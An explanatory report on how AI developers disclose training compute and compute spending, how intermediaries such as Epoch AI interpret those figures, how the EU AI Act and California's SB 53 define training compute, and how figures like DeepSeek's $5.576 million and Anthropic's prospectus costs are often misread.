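# Independent auditing and reuse of AI companies' compute and spending disclosures

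## Who reports AI compute and spending, and who uses the reports

Companies that build large AI models buy or rent a great deal of computation, and they occasionally publish how much they use and what they pay for it. These figures appear in research papers, blog posts for investors and filings required by stock-market regulators. Researchers, financial analysts and journalists collect the figures, convert them into common units and publish estimates, which others quote, chart and use to write policy.

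The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run global trends, defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Software trains a model by repeatedly feeding data through it and adjusting its internal settings. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects such figures, produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference means running a model after training, for customers or for the company's own staff.

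Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors that carry out many operations at once. Analysts often state a company's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total rated speed ("H100-equivalents"). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own huge numbers of chips, and outsiders have to guess how many each lab gets. When a company rents chips, the cloud provider is also a party to the contract and may have to report it too.

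People track training compute because it is a convenient single measure of how big a model-building effort is. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown roughly fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Lawmakers also use training compute to set compute thresholds, levels above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Epoch AI notes that some regulatory frameworks use 10²³ FLOP. An error of a factor of three hardly shows on a chart that spans many powers of ten, but it can change whether a model appears to exceed a legal threshold. Investors care more about spending. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

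### Five kinds of source

Technical papers give the most direct figures. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta put the training compute of the largest one at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists that number with the note "Stated in paper", followed by a check. The check multiplies six by the model's 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and by the 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text) it learned from, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the six, which is a rule of thumb. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass that adjusts the parameters takes about four. Readers can therefore test a paper's compute figure if the paper gives enough detail. Here, though, the parameter count, token count and compute figure all come from Meta, so the check shows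 only that they agree with each other.

Companies also make statements to investors or the press, in which they choose the unit, the years and the comparison. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that the company's computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (billion watts of electrical power) in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. She compared these figures with annualised revenue of $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion to argue that revenue follows compute.

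Companies have less choice about what they disclose in stock-market filings. Before it sells shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus, which in the United States is part of Form S-1. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), and the $8.95 billion figure comes from that filing. It is an accounting cost for all of Anthropic's computing, both training and inference, so nobody can get a FLOP count directly from it.

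A supplier's filing can reveal a customer's costs before the customer discloses them. SpaceX, which rents out data-centre capacity, filed its S-1 in May 2026. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The public learned of one of Anthropic's biggest bills five months before Anthropic published its own accounts. But suppliers edit what they file. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies, found a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for two groups of chips in an earlier draft of the SpaceX filing, and SpaceX removed the figure before it filed.

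Some reports reach only a regulator. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. The figures were not officially public for almost five months. Before that period ended, in late September, Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reported that the company had spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, based on a copy of the prospectus that its reporters had seen.

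### The intermediaries

An intermediary is a person or organization that collects, interprets or checks disclosures for others, and is neither the reporting company nor a regulator. Epoch AI is the central intermediary for compute. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled data on machine-learning models, and grew into an institute after a 2022 paper on training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Its partners include Stanford University's AI Index and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

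Epoch AI's best-known product is a database of AI models. It records the training compute that developers publish and, where possible, Epoch AI's own estimates for other models. Of the 3,731 models that Epoch AI counts in its documentation, only 1,429 (38%) have a training-compute figure and 225 (6%) have a cost figure. Each record also has a confidence label. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of three of the entry, "Likely" within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" within a factor of about thirty. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the training time and hardware.

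Other Epoch AI databases cover chip sales, chip owners, and data centres, which it tracks through satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (September 2025) presents a collection of revenue, funding and compute-spending figures for "researchers, policymakers, and the public". Many of these figures are taken from press reports, such as an OpenAI cloud bill that would "reportedly" exceed $15 billion in 2025.

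In Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford and several other universities grade companies on how much they disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that serves many purposes.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 companies scores out of 100, and nine of its indicators cover compute. A point shows that a company disclosed something, not that the disclosure is correct. For the 2024 edition, the team asked companies to write transparency reports, and several revealed the FLOP count and hardware behind their main model for the first time. Companies can later stop disclosing such figures. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

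Financial analysts write for people who might buy the shares, and often produce ratings. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note on the company, scored it 8.0 for "compute independence", based on the analysts' judgement. Journalists publish faster, and they interpret more than their headlines show. The SpaceX filing listed a monthly fee, which appeared as a three-year total in the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). That total is right if both sides keep the contract to the end, but Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice after paying about $3.75 billion more at the full rate. Bloomberg reported the exit clause in the body of the story. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) handled a similar problem more openly. Its table combines figures from the prospectus with the outlet's own split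 of the compute bill, which is marked "est."

Epoch AI lets anyone republish its data with credit, and many readers see the numbers somewhere else. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* charts Epoch AI's figures, using colour to separate the values that developers reported from the ones that Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI's own documentation defines "frontier model" inconsistently. Its overview, *Data on AI Models* (2025), uses the top ten models by training compute at release, while another part uses the top five. Anyone who copies a count of frontier models needs to know which definition produced it.

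### Reuse, interpretation and audit

Reuse means copying a figure into new work. Interpretation means deciding what the figure measures and what follows from it. An audit is an examination by an independent party, with access to the underlying records, that ends in a stated opinion on a claim. People confuse these terms and sometimes use them loosely. Epoch AI, for instance, uses "auditing accuracy" to mean checking the entries in its own database, which is useful but involves no access to a developer's own records.

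Epoch AI both reused and interpreted OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts. Friar wrote that the company had "~1.9 GW in 2025", and in September 2026 Epoch AI repeated the number as OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Friar had named only the year, and for a fleet that triples in twelve months, the average over the year is far below the level in December. Epoch AI's reading is probably right, since the annualised revenue in the same passage is also a snapshot rather than a yearly total.

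Epoch AI then converted the 1.9 gigawatts of electricity into computing power, estimating about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Friar's gigawatt figures show compute growing 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, while Epoch AI's estimates show it growing about 17-fold. Dividing the gigawatts by the H100-equivalents gives roughly 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 kilowatts in 2025, so the conversion implies that OpenAI's newer chips do far more computing per watt. That seems reasonable, but it is Epoch AI's claim. OpenAI never published a number of chips alongside its gigawatts, so it would be a mistake to cite "OpenAI's 1.7 million H100s" as a company disclosure.

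An auditor would first have to establish what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. Friar didn't specify whether it covers only chips in use or also capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet switched on, or whether it includes power for cooling. With a definition agreed, the auditor would check the figure against OpenAI's rental contracts, invoices and the cloud providers' power records, and then sign an opinion. Neither Friar nor Epoch AI mentions any such examination. Converting the figure into H100-equivalents, however carefully, can't reveal an error in the original figure.

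### Making a disclosure usable

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) is the standard source for the idea that publication alone achieves little. It compares eighteen policies that compel companies and other bodies to publish specific facts, among them corporate accounts, nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades. It describes an "action cycle" in which a discloser publishes information, users change what they do because of it, and the discloser notices and changes its own behaviour. A policy has *effects* once users act differently, but it is *effective* only if the disclosers' response serves the policy's aim. Shoppers who read a label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat have responded to the information without improving their heart health.

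Whether users respond depends, in this account, on whether the information is useful to them, fits how they already make decisions, and makes sense to them. Los Angeles restaurants post a letter grade at the door, where diners can see it as they choose where to eat. Safety sheets for workplace chemicals are much harder to use, and Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of the contents. A FLOP count in a technical paper is much more like the safety sheet than the letter grade.

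The policy brief *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) suggested that private and public groups could interpret data for the people who need it. Their book from the same year warns that such groups may exaggerate to pursue their own aims. A case in the brief that bears directly on compute shows that interpreters can make data easier to use without making it more reliable. American factories had to report their toxic emissions, and environmental groups and communities used the reports, but nobody audited the data systematically, so no one knew for sure how accurate it was.

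The framework only partly applies to AI. *Full Disclosure* is mainly about mandatory disclosure with a stated purpose, whereas much of what AI companies publish about compute is voluntary and has no agreed purpose. The cycle also needs a user with a choice to make. An investor who reads Anthropic's prospectus can decline to buy the shares, and an official with a training-compute estimate can ask whether a model has crossed a threshold. A member of the public who reads that OpenAI has 1.9 gigawatts has no comparable decision to make, and Fung and colleagues argue that extra information does little for people who believe they have few real choices.

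## What counts as training compute

Two developers could build identical models and still report different figures for training compute, because the definition leaves open which operations count as training. Nearly everyone includes pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. People disagree about whether to include related work such as failed experiments, generating training text with other models, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples). There are also two methods of counting operations, which can give different totals for the same work.

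### Counting from the architecture

This method is the rule of thumb that Epoch AI used to check Meta's Llama 3 figure. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the compute C in FLOP is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six in the formula is the number of operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models have a "mixture-of-experts" design that activates only some parameters for each token. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. Each parameter that a developer freezes, so that training no longer changes it, requires about four operations per token.

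The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens in a text to each other. That computation grows with the length of the text, so the formula undercounts training compute for models trained mostly on very long documents.

Reinforcement learning causes a bigger problem. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt takes forward passes, which a count of training tokens can miss. The extreme case in Erben and colleagues is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP, so counting only the training updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

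### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish.

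This method counts all computation on the developer's chips, whatever the training technique, so it can't separate work that a rule includes from work that the rule excludes if both ran on the same chips. It also misses computation on other companies' chips, for example when a developer pays for the outputs of a rival's model.

A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, meaning how many bits it uses to store each number. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. An outsider who assumes the wrong format will therefore misestimate training compute by about a factor of two.

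The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, even though an 8-bit operation is less exact than a 16-bit one and might seem to deserve less weight. Some support for this comes from Erben and colleagues, who observe that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers and the same total FLOP.

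Equal counting is harder to apply to designs such as BitNet, which stores each parameter in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such models. But they base 0.16 on the energy each operation uses, and under the equal-counting rule an addition is one operation however little energy it uses. A developer therefore couldn't use energy savings to reduce its total.

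### Both methods on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough information about Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its Llama 3 models, to estimate training compute with both methods. The architecture method, using 15.6 trillion training tokens, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reported.

The hardware method uses Meta's reported figures of about 30.8 million H100-hours, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, and utilisation between 38% and 43%. The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 in its examples, which would give 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips had always run at full speed. Multiplying by the utilisation gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10% to 24% more than the architecture method gives.

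Attention explains part of the gap. Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula with a detailed calculation that accounts for text length, and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵. Accounting for text length had a small effect because about 95% of the training used texts of around 8,000 tokens. A gap of 3% to 16% remains unexplained.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how engineers measure utilisation. They take the number of tokens the chips process per second, calculate how many operations those tokens require, and divide by the chips' peak speed. So if Meta's 38% to 43% were an average over all 30.8 million hours, the hardware method would give roughly the same answer as the detailed architecture calculation. It doesn't, which suggests that the hours include time when the chips ran more slowly or stood idle, or time that Meta spent on something other than the 15.6 trillion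 tokens. For example, chips that run at 41% utilisation for nine-tenths of their hours and stand idle for the rest average 37%. Using 37% in the hardware formula gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, which closes the gap.

It isn't clear what filled the extra time, though a breakdown of the hours would show it. Hardware failures occurred roughly every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these lowered utilisation by only about 1%. They also estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, added about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or another 1%.

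Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for results from both methods and investigate when they disagree. But if a developer calculates its utilisation from the same parameter and token counts used in the other method, an error in those counts will affect both results, and they will still agree. Comparing them is a much better test when the utilisation comes from the chips' own activity records.

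For 23 models with enough published detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose settling legal cases with the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). This is simple, but an average only works well if both methods are about equally likely to be too high or too low. The study calls the hardware estimate a natural ceiling because it typically includes all computation, whether or not a rule counts it. If that's right, averaging will tend to overstate the total.

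The European Commission lets developers choose their method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and they document their assumptions. All of the Llama figures above would pass. But a careless guess about utilisation can easily push an estimate outside that margin. The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation, which for Llama would give 5.5 × 10²⁵, about 45% above the architecture estimate.

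### Which activities belong in the total

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking, among other duties. The European Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

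The guidelines define training compute in two ways, so one model can have two correct totals under the same law. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. To find out whether the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must count cumulative compute, which as a general rule means "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

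The cumulative total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic data (model-produced text or other material) that isn't publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count the compute used for all 100. Developers can leave out evaluations, safety testing and the training of reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out calculations that software repeats because it discarded the intermediate results to save memory.

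Experiments don't count if they improve the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion because, they argue, a discarded experiment resembles an insight from somebody else's research paper. This is reasonable for describing a single model, but it makes the total a poor guide to how much computation the company needed to develop it. A developer might try a hundred approaches at small scale and report only the final training run.

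A large run that fails halfway is harder to classify. If the developer resumes training from a saved copy of the model, the compute used before the save counts because it shaped the final parameters. The compute used between the save and the failure didn't affect those parameters, and the guidelines don't mention this case. The developer could exclude it by analogy with failed experiments, but a hardware estimate based on total hours would include it.

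Merged models are another point of disagreement. If a developer builds one model from the parameters of several others, the European Commission wants the total to include the training compute of all of them. For a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining existing models rarely produces abilities that none of them had. They admit that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in several slightly smaller models.

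California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, has a much shorter definition. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the law by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. But the law has no rules for synthetic data, discarded experiments or merged models, and no margin of error. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold and below California's whichever method one uses.

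The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published its own method for measuring training compute in 2024. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, compared it with a draft of the Commission's guidelines. By their account, both allowed reasonable estimates, and the Forum's method excluded openly available resources. They criticise the two documents for, between them, limiting the count to end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations. Erben and colleagues are more favourable and say their own approach agrees with many of the Forum's recommendations.

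### A model trained on another model's outputs

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Rules for counting training compute treat it very differently, because the student's abilities come partly from computation done before its own training began.

In an invented example, a developer trains a private teacher model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The teacher then generates 20 trillion tokens of text, which takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. The developer throws away half of the text and trains a new model with 50 billion parameters on the remaining 10 trillion tokens, which takes only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

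Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the compute used to train the student and to generate all 20 trillion tokens, but not to train the teacher. The total is 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law presumes systemic risk. If the synthetic text is publicly accessible, the developer can leave out the compute used to generate it, and the total drops to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission allows this because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Still, it is strange that the developer could get below the threshold by publishing the text, without changing the model.

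SB 53 is less clear. The student was trained from scratch, so it isn't obviously a modification of the teacher, and a literal reading gives a total of 3 × 10²⁴. But the law doesn't state that its list of what the total "includes" is complete, so a court could read it more broadly. Counting the compute used to generate the text would still leave the student well below 10²⁶, and only counting the teacher's own training could put it above that threshold.

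Casper and colleagues say the Forum's method leaves out the teacher's training, and they want developers to include it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes the broadest definition, which counts every computation that could have changed the model if its result had been different. Under this rule, if another model wrote some of the teacher's training data, that model's training compute also counts, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the material.

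| Counting rule | What the developer adds to the student's own training | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, read literally | Nothing | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Erben and colleagues | Nothing, if other models could reuse the text | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Frontier Model Forum, as Casper and colleagues describe it | At most the generated text | 2.3 × 10²⁵ or less |
| European Commission, private text | The generated text, including the discarded half | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
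| Casper and colleagues | The generated text and the teacher's training | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | The generated text, the teacher's training and any models behind the teacher | 1.4 × 10²⁶ or more |

The highest total is nearly fifty times the lowest, a far larger gap than the one between the two counting methods for Llama. Erben and colleagues' result also depends on the type of distillation. If the teacher supplies probabilities for each possible next token instead of finished text, they would count the teacher's forward passes during the student's training. They acknowledge that leaving out reusable synthetic data fits badly with the AI Act, which explicitly includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute.

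Broad definitions can count the same compute more than once. If one teacher helps to train ten students, its 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP appears in all ten totals. That may be sensible for judging each student, but adding the ten totals would overstate how much compute the company used. It's also hard to know how much of a student's ability came from the teacher. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert an improvement that came from another model into a share of that model's compute.

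### The loopholes that Casper and colleagues want to close

Casper and colleagues note that developers have a reason to report low numbers when high ones trigger legal duties. They propose seven principles for counting compute and development cost. The main one is to count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system, whether or not the work was strictly necessary. Their example is the widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped to train V3. They call this the distillation loophole, and they supported the Commission's draft guidelines because the draft counted teacher models. The final guidelines, published in July 2025, leave most of the loophole open because they exclude the teacher's training and count only the compute used to generate its outputs. Generation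 takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so a teacher has to generate three times as many tokens as it trained on before generation uses as much compute as its training did.

Two of the principles are exemptions. Under one, developers wouldn't have to count free, openly available resources that already existed, because anyone can use them and records of how they were made are often poor. This would create a loophole, since a developer could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the compute already used. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released within, for example, the six months before the project began. The same rule could also stop developers from using the exemption by publishing synthetic text, as in the example above.

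Developers could also leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data. Otherwise, extra safety work could push a model over a threshold. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it's often difficult to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Casper and colleagues recognise this problem and would require a justification that an auditor can check. The exemption probably matters little for most safety work, because filtering and testing use far less computation than pre-training, and the Commission already excludes testing.

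Another principle calls for separate thresholds for cost and compute. A developer can pay people to write training data, which is expensive but uses no compute, or have a model write it, which is cheap but uses a lot. With only one threshold, the developer could choose whichever kind of data kept it below the limit. Having both also helps when one quantity is hard to measure, as when a company buys answers from another firm's model and knows what it paid but not how much compute they took.

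The remaining principles would allow reasonable estimates, require regular updates to the rules, and require developers to write an itemised report. For each activity, the report would describe the work, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. This would be useful even to people who prefer a narrower definition. Separate lines for pre-training, synthetic data and the teacher would let them work out the total under any of the rules in the table, which they couldn't do from a single FLOP figure.

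Casper and colleagues don't present their principles as a finished standard, and they accept that some cases will stay unclear, such as basic research that later contributes to several models.

### Training compute as a measure of capability

Regulators care about what a model can do and how dangerous it is, and training compute is only a proxy for that, so even a perfect count might not give them the information they want. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was generally more capable than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute, because OpenAI had started from a smaller model and put more effort into post-training.

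Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after specialised fine-tuning that added only about 2% to its compute. They also note that DeepSeek-R1 used around 20% of its compute after pre-training and gained a lot in reasoning ability. They judge that compute is a useful guide to how well a model predicts text, a weaker guide to its average performance across many tasks, and an unreliable guide to its performance on any individual task.

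OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so the GPT-5 comparison is an outside estimate. It also depends on how training compute is defined. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on text from larger models, a count that includes those models could change which of the two used more.

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, not rank them. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's presumption of systemic risk applies to both, regardless of which used more. Compute also has practical advantages over capability tests, because developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it to some extent. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy". Developers can contest a classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic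 risk on other grounds.

This reply works as long as most of the models that matter are above the threshold and not too many others are. The second condition is already in doubt. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ would include too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

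The first condition could fail as well. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing old base models and improving them with small amounts of further training, because capability would then rise with little increase in compute. They saw no sign of this when they wrote, but GPT-5 is a step in that direction if Epoch AI is right about it. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because it would bring in many weak models along with the few strong ones, and regulators would have to test them all to tell them apart.

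## What counts as compute spending

Compute spending is harder to define than FLOP, because one purchase of computing capacity can appear in several figures. Suppose a developer signs a five-year contract for chips, runs experiments on some of them, trains a new model on others and serves customers with the rest. A journalist could report the value of the contract, the year's bill, the research part of that bill or the cost of the new model, and call any of them compute spending. If someone buys the chips outright, capital expenditure is another possible figure.

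| Amount | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a final training run | The chip time that produced one released model | DeepSeek-V3, 2024: $5.576 million |
| Research compute spending | All computation for research and development, including experiments, failed runs and final training runs | Anthropic, first half of 2026: at least $5.93 billion, including internal use of Claude (estimate) |
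| Compute and infrastructure expense | The accounting cost of computing capacity in a period, for all workloads | Anthropic, first half of 2026: $8.95 billion |
| Capital expenditure | Money spent in a period on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets | Anthropic, first half of 2026: $482 million |
| Spending commitment | A contract to pay for future capacity | Anthropic to Google, April 2026 to July 2033: at least $114.5 billion |

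The estimate of research spending comes from Tom's Hardware. The capital expenditure figure appears in *Anthropic's S-1*, a reading of the prospectus by the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. Capital expenditure is only about a twentieth of the compute expense because Anthropic rents nearly all of its capacity. Comparing Anthropic with Meta on capital expenditure alone would therefore greatly understate Anthropic's use of compute.

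### Which amounts can be added

For a company that rents its chips, the cost of a final training run is part of research compute spending, which is part of compute and infrastructure expense. Adding any of these together counts the same chip-hours more than once. Spending on separate workloads can be added, so research, internal use, service to paying customers and service to free users should sum to the total expense for the period.

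Companies record capital expenditure as an expense later, through depreciation. If a company pays $5 billion for chips and spreads the cost evenly over five years, it reports $5 billion of capital expenditure in the first year and $1 billion of depreciation in each of the five. Adding these figures together gives $10 billion, twice what the company paid. The cash spent in a year is capital expenditure plus rental payments, without depreciation.

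Commitments become expense as suppliers deliver the capacity. One can add the expense to date to the commitments that remain on that date, but adding a year's expense to the commitments at the start of that year counts some spending twice.

A total of commitments also combines obligations that differ in how firm they are and when they fall due. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic must pay Google the agreed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Its contracts with SpaceXAI are worth "up to $120.5 billion", but Anthropic can leave them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. A deal with AMD, another chipmaker, has no fixed dollar amount, though Anthropic expects it to exceed $20 billion. Only $69.8 billion of the roughly $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed to purchases and leases falls due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's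 *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Adding amounts across companies is even riskier because it can count the same spending twice. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase is Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent is Anthropic's compute expense, so an industry total that includes both is too high. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, also describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first deal raised $35 billion. Adding that debt to Anthropic's future rent would count the same chips twice, even though both are real obligations.

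### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

The best-known confusion of these amounts began with the technical report on V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although the report stated its figure quite carefully. Published in December 2024, it listed a total of 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million.

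DeepSeek's figure for training V3 is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost, because the company used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The estimate is proportional to the assumed rental price, so at $3 per chip-hour it would be $8.4 million. Buying the chips would have cost far more, about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each, although DeepSeek could keep using them after the run, which took less than two months.

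According to the report, the $5.576 million covered only the official training of V3, meaning the final training run, and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of training DeepSeek-R1. Casper and colleagues object to the omission of R1's training cost.

Few people outside the field noticed the figure until DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several tests. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Many reports that month said DeepSeek had built its AI for less than $6 million, often without mentioning the exclusions, and some attributed the figure to R1 instead of V3. They compared it with the billions that American companies were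 spending on AI. But those billions were mostly capital expenditure on data centres that would train many models and serve customers for years, whereas DeepSeek's figure was the notional rent for a single training run.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, responded at the end of January with an estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. It put the capital cost of their servers at around $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed these numbers, and the fund also used the chips for trading. The $1.6 billion estimate covers capital expenditure for two businesses over several years, so it isn't the true cost of V3 either.

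Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the cost of one final training run with that of another, which most comparisons in the press did not do. In an essay that January, he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that figure, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper than a somewhat older American one, which Amodei argued was roughly what the usual yearly fall in training costs would predict. He had an interest in the matter, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls on chips, and he gave no exact figure that anyone could check.

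### The expense lines of Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's report on the listing took the company's results from an amended S-1 of 2 November, which added the third quarter to the October version. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the annual accounts in the filing are audited but the 2026 results are not. They co-direct the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for better corporate reporting on AI.

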